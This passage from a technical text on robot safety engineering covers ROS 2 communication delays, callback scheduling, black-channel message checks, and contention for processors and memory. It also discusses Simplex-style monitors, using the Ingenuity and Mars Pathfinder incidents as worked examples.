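Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2*, measured the delay this repetition adds. They connected two computers by cable, deliberately discarded a fixed share of the packets and sent 5,000 messages in each of 270 combinations of settings. The table gives the average delays for a message every 100 ms and a heartbeat every 50 ms, with delays of up to 3 ms counted as zero.

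| Message size | 5% of packets lost | 25% of packets lost |
|---|---|---|
| One packet | 1.7 ms | 31 ms |
| Ten packets | 13 ms | 125 ms |

The average delays understate the safety risk. At 5% loss, about 94% of the one-packet messages arrived immediately, so the others must have taken about 30 ms on average, which is nearly all of the 33 ms of slack in the protective route.

Nor does the "reliable" option set an upper limit. A repeat succeeds only if the heartbeat, the answer and the repeated packet all get through, which at 5% loss has a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86. The probability that a message is still missing after three rounds is then

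0.05 × (1 − 0.86)³ ≈ 1 in 7,000.

At ten messages a second, this happens about every 12 minutes, and each time the message is more than 100 ms late. The calculation assumes that packets are lost independently, but radio interference often comes in bursts, which would make long delays more frequent. The experiment also excluded congestion and the varying delays of real Wi-Fi.

Large messages are more likely to be lost because the network splits them into packets, and losing a single packet can spoil the whole message. In *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 messages of each size without retransmission. Over cable, every message arrived. Over Wi-Fi with 1% of packets lost, 77% of the 33 KB messages arrived but only 9% of the 330 KB messages. These rates are close to the predicted 80% (0.99²²) for a 33 KB message, which needs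 22 packets, and 11% (0.99²²⁰) for a 330 KB message, which needs 220. This is a good reason to run the detector on the robot instead of sending camera pictures over Wi-Fi to a server, since a list of detected people fits into one packet and a picture doesn't.

Reliable delivery is sometimes a better choice than best effort for moving robots. In an experiment with robots that navigated together over a 5G network, *Modeling and Validation of Quality of Control for Edge-Offloaded Collaborative Navigation* (2026) found that their control score was 51.5% higher with reliable delivery, because with best effort they often missed updates. However, reliable delivery also placed a higher and more variable demand on the network. On a network that is already full, resending messages can add to the congestion that delayed them.

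The right setting depends on whether a newer message will soon replace a lost one. A new list of people arrives 100 ms after the last, so resending a lost list is of little use. An operator's "cancel" is sent only once, so it needs reliable delivery. The stop order needs a limit on its delay, which neither setting guarantees.

### How the callback scheduler adds delay

A message that has reached the right computer may still have to wait inside the receiving program. A ROS 2 program does its work in callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires, and a scheduler called the executor decides their order. According to Casini and colleagues, the default executor collects the callbacks that are ready, runs them one at a time without interruption, and looks for new ones only after finishing the whole batch. Within a batch, timer callbacks run first, then those for topic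 messages, and callbacks of the same type run in the order the program registered them.

Suppose a program registers three message callbacks in order. The first updates a map in 20 ms, the second writes a log in 10 ms and the third handles "cancel" in 1 ms. A "cancel" message arrives just after the executor has collected the first two callbacks, so it waits 30 ms while they run. If new map and log messages have arrived by then, those two callbacks run first again, and the "cancel" callback starts 60 ms after its message arrived. Registering it first would cut the wait to 30 ms.

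Each batch contains a callback at most once, even if several messages are waiting for it. If three lists of people have piled up, the program needs three batches to reach the newest. Limiting the queue to one message usually helps, but research that Casini and colleagues summarise found cases in which overwriting old messages made the chain slower. The executor can also skip a timer's turn if it is running too late. Skipping one run of the planner adds 50 ms to the reaction time, so the sum of 317 ms holds only if the team has ruled out such skips.

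This description applies to releases from 2020 to 2024. The newer Jazzy release has moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival, but Casini and colleagues are unsure whether this will last. A team should therefore recalculate its reaction times when it changes release. Better settings can also reduce delay. In one study from the survey, researchers automatically optimised the settings of an autonomous racing car's software, including its timers and priorities. This cut the calculated limit on the delay by up to 50.2% and the longest measured delay by 19.8%.

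### The black channel

Even with well-chosen settings, the stop order passes through middleware, switches and cables that may not have been developed to a safety standard. With the black-channel method, engineers don't have to prove these parts safe. They assume that everything between the sender and receiver may lose, delay, repeat, reorder or corrupt a message, and they design the sender and receiver so that these faults can be detected. The sender adds a checksum (a number calculated from the contents), a sequence number and a timestamp to each message, and the receiver checks all three. The receiver also has a timeout, the longest it will wait for a valid message.

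*Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method inside a robot, between programs that share one chip. The table shows how the design reacts.

| Fault | How the receiver detects it | First reaction | Reaction if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The checksum doesn't match | Discard and try again | Safe stop |
| Repetition or reordering | The sequence number is out of order | Discard | Restricted operation |
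| Delay | The timestamp is too old | Restricted operation | Safe stop |
| Loss | The timeout expires | Try again | A separate safety unit overrides the motors |

Their list leaves out misattribution. To guard against it, each message also needs an identifier for its sender. Yen and colleagues measured the timing of the robot's control cycle, but they have not yet injected faults to test whether the checks in the table catch them.

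On the invented robot, the wheels must stop even if a stop order is lost. The safety controller can therefore send a "clear to move" message every 20 ms, and the drives brake if no valid one arrives in time. The timeout then limits the network delay. With a 30 ms timeout, losing one message stops the robot. To tolerate one loss, the drives would have to wait more than 40 ms. With a 45 ms timeout, the gap to a person closes by 117 mm before the drives react, which is more than the 86 mm available. The team has to accept more unnecessary stops, slow the robot down or enlarge the zone.

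The timeout and the timestamp detect different faults. If the video traffic delays every "clear to move" message by 300 ms, the messages still arrive every 20 ms, so the timeout never expires. The drives need the timestamps to detect that the messages are old, and this works only if their clocks agree with the safety controller's.

A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted messages. The drives receive 180,000 messages an hour, so if noise corrupted every one of them, a bad message would get through about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. The failure-rate calculation for the protective route allows the whole link only 10⁻⁹ an hour, which limits noise to corrupting about four messages an hour. Repeated corruption therefore has to stop the robot, even if the receiver has caught every case so far. Protecting against an intruder requires authentication, because an intruder can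 calculate a matching checksum.

The method cannot detect a wrong value that the network delivers correctly. If the scanner freezes and keeps sending its last scan of an empty floor with new sequence numbers and timestamps, the messages pass every check. A distance also passes if the new detector measured it from the camera instead of the front edge of the base. Catching either error requires checking the content, with a second sensor or through the contract between the components.

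The black channel turns most communication faults into a stop but does not ensure that messages arrive, so it suits only a machine that is safe when stopped.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

A helicopter in the air has no such option. On 22 May 2021, NASA's helicopter Ingenuity made its sixth flight on Mars. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Ingenuity's chief pilot Håvard Grip, the plan was to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s, fly 15 m south while taking pictures, then fly 50 m northeast and land.

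The Ingenuity helicopter calculated its position, speed and tilt from a sensor that measured acceleration and rotation, and its control system adjusted the flight 500 times a second. Small errors in the calculated values add up, so the helicopter corrected them using a camera that took 30 pictures of the ground each second. For each picture, the navigation program read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples in the sand should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the picture. It treated any difference as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's motion.

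About 54 seconds into the flight, near the end of the first leg, a glitch caused a single picture to be lost. The loss alone would hardly have mattered, since the next picture was due a thirtieth of a second later, but every picture after that arrived with the wrong timestamp. The program therefore compared each picture with a prediction for a different moment, found differences that did not exist, and made a good estimate worse by correcting for them. The helicopter began to speed up, slow down and tilt back and forth by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked.

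The helicopter continued in this way through the remaining legs and landed safely within about 5 m of the intended place. Grip gives two main reasons for the safe landing. The engineers had given the control system a large stability margin, so it could tolerate considerable errors, including timing errors, without losing control. They had also designed the helicopter to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, to keep its motion estimate smooth. Once it did, the oscillation stopped and the helicopter touched down level and at the planned speed. Grip also credits the rotors, motors and power supply, which coped with the extra demand.

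A sequence number would have revealed the missing picture but not corrected the later timestamps. To protect against this fault, the camera has to attach the time to each picture and cover both with one checksum before sending them. The receiver can then detect a picture paired with the wrong time, and the helicopter can fly without the camera for a while, as it did during the landing.

The same fault could occur on the invented robot if the planner uses timestamps to place people on its map. When the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, a timestamp error of one picture (33 ms) misplaces a standing person by 33 mm. The planner tolerates a total error of 0.2 m, but the detector's distances may already be wrong by 0.1 m. That leaves 0.1 m for timestamp errors, which is enough for three pictures (99 mm) but not four (132 mm).

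## Keeping components apart on shared processors and memory

The general route's reaction time of 317 ms relies on each program finishing within its response time, such as 4 ms for the motion controller. Those times depend on what else is running on the main computer. A program that always finishes on time when the team tests it alone may finish late when the detector, the planner and the app's server program run at the same time, even if none of them sends it a message.

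### Why robots share computers

Robot builders used to avoid this problem by giving each job its own computer. Yen and colleagues describe teams running motor control on small microcontrollers and perception on separate Linux computers. But every extra computer adds cost, wiring and connectors that can fail, and robots now carry more cameras, learned models and network connections. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) attributes the move to chips with several processor cores to savings in size, weight, power and money, but warns that tasks on such chips can make each other miss deadlines.

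Each core runs one program at a time, but the cores usually share the main memory and some cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data), and often a graphics processor (GPU), which runs learned models. One program can delay another by occupying a core, holding a lock on shared data, pushing the other's data out of the cache, filling the path to memory or keeping the GPU busy. It can also heat the chip until it slows down, or make it draw so much current that the voltage dips.

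### Calculating a response time

Most real-time systems give each program a fixed priority. The operating system always runs the most urgent program that is ready and interrupts any less urgent one. On a single core, a program's longest response time R is

R = C + ⌈R/T₁⌉ × C₁ + ⌈R/T₂⌉ × C₂ + …

C is the program's own longest execution time. The more urgent programs have longest execution times C₁, C₂ and so on, and start every T₁, T₂ and so on. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, so each bracketed value is the maximum number of times a more urgent program can start before this one finishes. Because R is on both sides of the equation, the engineer begins with R = C and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

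Suppose the invented robot's motion controller shares a core with a higher-priority driver task that reads the wheel sensors. The driver task needs 1 ms of processor time every 4 ms, and the motion controller needs 3 ms every 10 ms. The table shows the calculation for these times, and again for when heavy memory use by other cores makes both tasks take 1.8 times as long.

| Step | Tested alone | Stretched by 1.8 |
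|---|---|---|
| Start with R = C | 3 ms | 5.4 ms |
| First repeat | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 ms | 5.4 + 2 × 1.8 = 9 ms |
| Second repeat | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 ms | 5.4 + 3 × 1.8 = 10.8 ms |
| Third repeat | No change | 5.4 + 3 × 1.8 = 10.8 ms |

The motion controller passes its test with 6 ms to spare but misses its 10 ms deadline when the memory is busy. The busy memory stretches execution times by a factor of 1.8, but the controller's response time grows by a factor of 2.7 because the longer it runs, the more often the driver task interrupts it. The response time also jumps with each extra interruption. At a stretch of 1.60 the controller finishes in 8.0 ms, but at 1.61 it needs 9.7 ms because the driver task starts a third time before it finishes. A team that measures 8.0 ms with a busy memory may therefore overestimate its margin.

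Even at 1.8, the two programs together use 99% of the processor's time, so it isn't overloaded. But if they keep starting in the same pattern, every second cycle is late.

The equation's result is only as accurate as the execution times the engineer enters. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) treats a task's longest execution time as a function of the share of cache and memory bandwidth the task receives. A time measured on an otherwise idle chip therefore applies only to a program that has all of the cache and memory bandwidth to itself.

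A late detector matters more to the person in front of the robot than a late motion controller does. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers only 11 mm in the motion controller's extra 6.8 ms. If the same contention stretches the detector's run time from 80 ms to 144 ms, the detector can no longer start every 100 ms. If it then skips every second start, the reaction time grows by 164 ms, and the person walks another 26 cm. The safety controller has its own computer, so this contention doesn't delay the protective route.

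### The Mars Pathfinder resets

The equation also assumes that programs never wait for each other. Programs that share data often do, because each locks the data while reading or changing it so that no other program interferes halfway. An urgent program that needs the lock has to wait for whichever program holds it, however unimportant.

A lock of this kind kept resetting the computer of Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander that reached Mars in July 1997. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, explains the cause. He led the team that wrote the flight software. A single processor controlled the spacecraft and exchanged data with its instruments in a cycle of 125 ms. A scheduling task, which had almost the highest priority, prepared each cycle. A distribution task, slightly less urgent, had to pass on the incoming data before the scheduling task ran again. The task that handled weather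 data had a low priority. The failure took five steps:

1. The weather task took a lock inside an operating-system function that it used to wait for messages.
2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it released the lock.
3. The distribution task tried to send new data to the weather task, needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not continue and release the lock.
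5. The scheduling task started, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because tasks of medium priority hold up a more urgent one. The spacecraft lost none of the data it had already collected, but it had to postpone the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

The fix was priority inheritance. While an urgent task waits for a lock, the task holding it runs at the urgent task's priority, so medium-priority tasks can't interrupt it. Jones and Reeves (1997) trace the method to a 1990 paper by Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky. The operating system already offered it, but its supplier, Wind River, had switched it off by default for this function to save time. Reeves's team had switched it on for other locks but overlooked this one. The setting applied to every lock of the same type, so the team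 had to check the whole system for side effects before sending the change to Mars.

Reeves says the team saw the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it. It appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. The team had tested up to the highest data rates it expected, but the rates on Mars were higher. Once the engineers knew which activities to repeat, they reproduced the reset in the laboratory in less than 18 hours, helped by a recording tool they had deliberately left in the flight software.

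With priority inheritance, an engineer can account for locks by adding a term B to the response-time equation, for the longest time that a less urgent program can delay the program being analysed. Suppose the app's server program locks the robot's position record for up to 0.5 ms, and the motion controller needs that record. Without the memory contention, the controller's response time rises from 4 to 5.5 ms, because the extra half millisecond pushes it into the driver task's next run. Without inheritance, the planner could run for 30 ms while the server program still held the lock, and the motion controller would miss three cycles.

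### Cache and memory

Programs that share no data can still compete for cache and memory. In *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Martins and Pinto (2023) measured the resulting slowdown on a four-core ARM chip. They tested four hypervisors, which divide one computer among several operating systems. One core ran test programs typical of cars and industrial controllers, while another program on two other cores continuously wrote to memory. With three of the hypervisors, the test programs took up to about 2.05 times as long. With the fourth, seL4 and its companion software, they took up to 2.25 times as long. The stretch of 1.8 in the worked example is therefore realistic. Martins and Pinto note that they had not tuned the interfering program to cause the largest slowdown.

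In the same study, cache colouring, which reserves part of the shared cache for each operating system, removed nearly all of the extra cache misses but not all of the delay. One program's slowdown fell from 105% to 58%. Up to 20 percentage points of the remaining slowdown came from colouring itself, which leaves each program less cache and makes memory address lookups less efficient. The rest came from competition deeper in the chip, for example on the path to main memory.

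Main memory consists of banks that work in parallel. Requests to different banks can overlap, but requests to different rows of the same bank have to wait for each other, usually for about 60 ns each. One request fetches 64 bytes, so in the worst case the whole memory delivers only

64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB/s.

In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) measured a memory bandwidth of 1.04 GB/s on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in many robots. Its advertised peak is about 200 times higher, at 204.8 GB/s. On a Raspberry Pi 5, three programs that together wrote less than 0.44 GB/s, only to one memory bank, slowed a fourth program by a factor of 88. Programs that spread far more traffic over all the banks caused much less slowdown.

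Sullivan and colleagues wrote these programs to attack a single memory bank. Ordinary robot software spreads its requests more evenly, so an 88-fold slowdown is unlikely to happen by accident. But the result means that a team can't conclude from low total memory traffic that its programs don't slow each other down.

### Large learned models

Learned models that turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements are usually too slow to control a robot alone. In *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), such models took 304 to 2,603 ms per calculation on a Jetson AGX Orin, but delicate handling requires a new command at least every 33 ms or so. Many robots therefore run a large model beside a small, fast controller, and the two compete for the same hardware.

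Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, simulated a chip on which a motor controller and a language model shared one AI accelerator. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Giving the language model faster memory only reduced this to 72%, because the controller still had to wait for the model's long calculations to end. The misses disappeared when the researchers also cut those calculations into short slices and let the controller run between them. They tested only one combination of programs, and only in simulation, but any accelerator that finishes each job before starting the next can delay an urgent job by up to the length of its longest job.

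On real boards, programs can slow each other down even when they run on different processors. In *EdgePace*, Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026) processed four camera streams on the main processor of a small Jetson board while running a second program. A program that only calculated on the GPU made almost no difference. With a program that kept the memory busy, the camera processing missed 73% of its deadlines, and with a small language model it missed 18%. A processor-load display would not have revealed the cause, since the processors had spare capacity.

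Mei and colleagues then wrote a scheduler that pauses the language model between short pieces of work when the cameras are about to run late. It reduced missed deadlines from 18.3% to 7.7%, and the model kept 72% of its speed. They also tested the scheduler on a simulated robot arm that followed a moving target, with the sensing programs running on real boards. On the most powerful board, the arm's sensing missed no deadlines without a model, 23% alongside a model that handles both pictures and text, and 7.5% once the scheduler was added. The arm takes 20 readings a second, so 7.5% means about three late readings every two seconds. That may be acceptable for following a target, but a safety function can't depend on sensing that is late this often.

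The scheduler measures how long the camera programs wait for memory. Mei and colleagues found that total memory traffic was a poor warning sign of late frames. With the alarm threshold set at 28 GB/s, it caught only 45% of the late frames, and 94% of the alarms were false. This fits Sullivan and colleagues' finding that the damage depends more on where the traffic goes than on how much there is.

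### Heat and power

A processor that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models on robots, lists heat and battery power among eight barriers to reliable operation. According to the survey, high-resolution image models work in bursts that can use up the memory bandwidth and overheat the chip, especially if it has no fan.

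If heat slows the main computer to 60% of its normal speed, execution times can grow by two thirds. The motion controller then takes exactly 10 ms, which leaves no margin for memory contention. A ten-minute test in a cool laboratory won't reveal this, because the robot gets hot enough only after working for a long time on a warm day. Separating the programs also can't protect them from a voltage dip in the shared battery, which restarts all of them at once.

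### How aircraft keep functions apart

On modern aircraft, many functions share computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. Designers aim for robust partitioning, which, according to Rushby, protects the functions from each other as if each still had its own computer. On a processor, no function should be able to write into another's memory, monopolise the processor or corrupt the processor's internal state. A strong operating system can enforce these rules, but Rushby has more confidence in a separation kernel, a hypervisor that does little else and is therefore easier to check.

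The designers also fix which functions belong to which partition and which partitions may communicate. On an aircraft, this configuration runs to many megabytes, so engineers can make mistakes in it. The separation lets them add a function without invalidating what they have already established about the others. On a robot, for example, the team could update the app without repeating the motion controller's timing tests.

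Rushby notes that partitioning alone can guarantee that no information flows from one partition to another, which is enough for some security requirements. But safety usually depends on what the components do together. A partition stops the detector from overwriting the planner's memory, but it does not stop the detector from sending the planner a list with a person missing.

### Choosing a remedy for a robot

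A robot builder can choose among several remedies, which differ in what they leave shared.

| Remedy | What it separates | What the programs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time Linux | Processor time, according to priority | Operating system, cache, memory bandwidth, GPU, heat, power |
| Pinning programs to cores | Processor time, by giving important programs their own cores | The same as with real-time Linux |
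| Memory-bandwidth limits | Part of the memory traffic | Operating system, cache space, GPU, heat, power |
| Separation kernel | Memory contents, processor time and permitted communication | Cache and memory bandwidth, unless the team adds limits; heat, power |
| Static hypervisor | Operating systems, cores, memory regions and devices | Cache and memory bandwidth, unless the team adds limits; heat, power |
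| Separate computers | Everything on the chip | Network, battery and settings, unless the team separates those too |

Real-time Linux lets urgent programs interrupt almost everything else, including most of the operating system's own work. Separate Linux processes normally can't overwrite each other's memory, so Yen and colleagues are too sweeping when they say that real-time Linux offers no spatial isolation, the protection of one program's memory from another. ROS 2 nodes that share a process do lack this protection, and a crash in the operating system stops all nodes, even those in separate processes.

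Pinning takes little effort and can be effective. If the team moves the driver task to another core, nothing interrupts the motion controller, which finishes in 5.4 ms even with a stretch of 1.8. The team has to measure the stretch again, because the driver task now competes for memory from its new core.

Limiting the memory bandwidth of less important nodes reduces how much they slow down the important ones. *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) added such limits to ROS 2 on a Jetson AGX Orin. A control node with its own core checks the memory use of the less important nodes, for example every millisecond. If they exceed their budget, it pauses them until the next period begins, typically after 5 ms. The pause took effect less than 0.2 ms after the node published a reading above the limit. With budgets of 15% to 30% of the bandwidth, the important nodes ran almost as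 fast as they did alone, while the less important nodes that used memory most heavily became much slower.

These results don't guarantee that a deadline will be met, because Altonaga Puente and colleagues report average slowdowns. They also fixed the processor's clock speed, so the results leave out the effect of heat. Their version counts only requests from the processor cores, so it would miss traffic from a person detector running on the GPU.

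MemGuard, the best-known limiter, has a reputation for high overhead because an earlier comparison reported that it slowed programs by up to 1.79 times. *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (Chen, Yun and Mancuso, 2026) repeated the tests with a modern version and found much lower overhead. Yun is one of MemGuard's original developers, so an independent repetition would be welcome.

Even a low-overhead limiter has to be very strict to cover the worst case, in which all the traffic goes to one bank. On a simulated chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to hold three cores to 53 MB/s to keep the fourth within about 10% of its normal speed. When they set the limit for each bank separately, the three cores achieved 5.7 times as much on average, with almost the same protection. But per-bank limits need a change to the chip, so a robot builder can't simply install them.

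A static hypervisor gives each operating system fixed cores, memory and devices when the computer starts. Martins and Pinto found that three of the four hypervisors they measured slowed programs by less than 1% when the other operating systems were idle. These three also delayed interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. On Jailhouse, one of the three, the delay rose from 0.2 µs without a hypervisor to 1.1 µs, and to 7.7 µs when another operating system was busy. These delays are negligible for a robot with a 10 ms control cycle. With seL4's companion software, the delay reached 86 µs, which matters more for an arm with a 1 ms cycle. The formal proof that seL4's code matches its specification doesn't guarantee that a program finishes on time.

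The slowdowns of 105% and more occurred even though a hypervisor separated the programs, so the team also needs bandwidth limits. *H-MBR* (2025) describes how a hypervisor can reserve memory bandwidth for each operating system. Separate computers avoid the problem entirely, so the invented robot's safety controller should keep its own. For the general route, pinning and bandwidth limits are probably enough, because a late motion controller can't delay the protective stop. A hypervisor is worthwhile if the motion controller must keep running when Linux crashes, for instance because the arm could otherwise drop a heavy part.

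### Jiao

Jiao, the robot architecture by Yen and colleagues, uses Jailhouse to divide one chip into three partitions. The first runs Linux, ROS 2 and the users' applications. The second runs motor control and has direct access to the network that connects the motors. The third contains a small safety unit that can switch off the motors and apply the brakes through its own electrical connections. The partitions exchange messages through shared memory, which Jiao treats as a black channel.

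To measure the benefit of partitions, researchers recorded the commands sent to a six-jointed industrial arm for ten minutes without partitions and again with them, running the same realistic mix of programs each time. The arm should receive a command every millisecond, and jitter is the deviation from that interval.

| Measure | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the jitter | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
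| Largest jitter | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles with more than 50 µs of jitter | 2.04% | None |
| Missed cycles | None | None |

The experiment provides good evidence that partitions made the timing steadier, which helps several joints move together smoothly. It provides much less evidence about safety. The controller missed no cycles even without partitions, and a person and a robot closing at 2.6 m/s get less than 1 mm nearer in 321.5 µs. The steadier timing may leave more room for heavier workloads, but Yen and colleagues tested only one workload. The chip has a real-time core as well as four ordinary ones, and they don't state which core ran the partitioned controller. If it was the real-time core, part of the improvement may have come from the different hardware.

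More importantly, a partition should keep motor control running, or let it stop safely, when Linux crashes or a program runs out of control. Yen and colleagues injected no faults, so they haven't tested this. The largest jitter they measured in ten minutes is also not an upper limit, because a rare pattern of memory use could cause more.

Customisation may matter more to a workshop than jitter. Engineers who know the whole system set a car's configuration at the factory, but a robot's integrator, the company that installs it for a particular job, keeps changing the robot's configuration after it leaves the factory. Yen and colleagues rated six kinds of robot component by their effect on safety and by how often people retune them. Force limits and servo gains, which determine how strongly a motor corrects its position, rated high on both. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not a count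 of actual changes, but they are plausible because an integrator has to adjust both settings whenever the arm handles a heavier part.

Jiao therefore doesn't let applications write such values directly into the control partition. An integrator uses the usual ROS commands, and a service checks that each value has the right type and lies within its permitted range. The control partition checks the message again and applies the whole update at once, so the arm never runs on a mixture of old and new settings. If a check fails, it keeps the last valid settings. This protects against damaged messages and out-of-range values, but not against plausible mistakes. For example, a slightly wrong length for the base passes every check, and the control partition will use it in its calculations even if the partitions are perfectly separated.

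## Containing failures with monitors and an independent stop

Some faults will pass every check and reach the motion controller, so the robot needs a way to limit the harm they cause. A monitor is a simpler component that watches another and overrides it when the robot is about to break a safety limit. The invented robot's scanner and safety controller already act as a monitor, because they can stop the drives whatever the general route commands.

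### The Simplex design

The classic design of this kind is Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple, verified controller can take over, and a switch selects between them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to install new software in a running factory without risking a shutdown.

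Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to explain the idea. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved a slow one correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

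A robot seldom has such a check, because nobody can tell quickly whether a path is the right one. Sha proposes judging each command by the state it would lead to. The switch rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can stabilise.

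On the invented robot, the general route is the complex controller, braking is the simple one, and the safety controller switches between them. Even if the general route chooses a bad path, the safety controller won't intervene unless someone is within 1.5 m.

*Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, compares a simple backup with ordinary redundancy. In its example, a component that fails once in ten years on average has a 22% chance of lasting 15 years. Three copies with majority voting have only a 13% chance, because by then at least two of the three have probably failed. The original with a backup one-tenth as complex has an 89% chance. The comparison favors the backup because it assumes that failures rise in proportion to complexity, that the two fail independently and that the switch always works. But it shows why a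 backup that only has to brake can be better than a second copy of the planner.

### Using a component without depending on it

The Illinois slides give the design rule as "use but do not depend on less reliable components". A critical component may use another component's service, but it must still provide its own critical service whatever faults the other component has.

The slides apply this to a fatal operation. An anaesthetist paused a patient's ventilator for an X-ray, went to help with film stuck under the table, and forgot to restart the ventilator. A central computer could pause and restart the ventilator, but then the patient's breathing would depend on that computer and its network. In a better design, the computer can only request a pause, and a timer inside the ventilator ends the pause. The "clear to move" message works the same way on the invented robot, because the drives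 brake by themselves when valid messages stop arriving.

By this rule, the robot's protective route still depends on too much, because the safety controller shares a settings file with the planner. The team should give the safety controller its own set of the robot's dimensions, measured and entered separately.

Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component or the switch, the simple component must always run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers assume possible. If the monitor shares a computer with the programs it watches, partitions can help ensure the first two.

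### Taking over in time

Detection, switching and braking must all finish before the robot can reach a person. Suppose the robot drives at speed v, the person walks towards it at speed u, the brakes act after a delay t and the robot then slows at a rate a. It stops in time only if the gap is larger than

(v + u) × t + u × v/a + v²/(2a)

The terms are the distance the two close before the brakes act, the distance the person walks while the robot brakes, and the braking distance. With the protective route's delay of 140 ms, a person walking at 1.6 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², the gap depends on speed as follows:

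| Robot's speed | Gap it needs |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.41 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 1.14 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.76 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.42 m |

These distances leave out outstretched hands, measurement errors and network delay. They show that a fixed 1.5 m zone is stricter than necessary for a slow robot. A switch that accounts for speed could let the robot move slowly past a workbench instead of stopping in front of it. But the safety controller would then need a trustworthy speed measurement, which adds a component that the protection depends on.

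Such a switch also has to check whether the robot could still stop in time after carrying out a command. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, the gap is 0.8 m and the motion controller commands 1.0 m/s. The present state is safe, but the robot could no longer stop in time once it had sped up, so the switch has to reject the command now.

Replacing a faulty controller also takes time. Sha and colleagues describe a group of three computers in which one leads and the others monitor it. If a majority finds that the leader has broken the agreed limits, another computer takes over within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable, which is at most 40 ms with a sampling period of 20 ms. At full speed, adding 40 ms to the existing 140 ms delay would close the gap by another 104 mm, more than the 86 mm that remain of the 1.5 m zone.

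### When the monitor becomes the weakest component

A monitor's coverage is the share of dangerous failures that it detects in time. The earlier estimate of one collision in 9 million hours assumed that the scanner's coverage was perfect. Now suppose that one in ten of the detector's misses leads to a command that would hit someone. The general route then issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, a rate λ of 10⁻³ per hour. If the monitor's coverage is c, accidents happen at a rate of

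λ × (1 − c)

If the monitor catches 99% of dangerous commands, the accident rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one accident in 11 years of continuous running. To reach 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor has to catch 99.99%.

The monitor can also fail, at a rate μ, and a share β of the dangerous commands may have a cause that disables the monitor as well. The total is then roughly

λ × (1 − c) + μ + β × λ

The second term assumes that nobody notices a dead monitor until the next dangerous command. This is slightly pessimistic, because the yearly test would find about a tenth of the failures before then. The table uses the protective route's failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for μ.

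| Coverage | β | Missed commands | Monitor failures | Common causes | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.99% | 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.999% | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

At 99% coverage, almost all accidents come from commands the monitor misses, so more reliable hardware would hardly help. Above about 99.99%, the monitor becomes the weakest component because its own failures cause more accidents than its misses do. Even perfect coverage would leave about 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. In the last row, one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, such as a wrong length in the settings file, and the total is almost six times as high as in the second row.

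High coverage is also hard to demonstrate. Even if the monitor never misses, it takes about 30,000 realistic trials to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one dangerous command in 10,000. Misses are also unevenly spread across situations. The scanner may detect almost every pair of legs, but it always reacts too late when the 1.6 m pipe points at someone. If the robot carries such pipes for 1% of its driving time, and dangerous commands are as likely then as at other times, coverage can't exceed 99%, however well the scanner detects legs.

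### Safe-ROS

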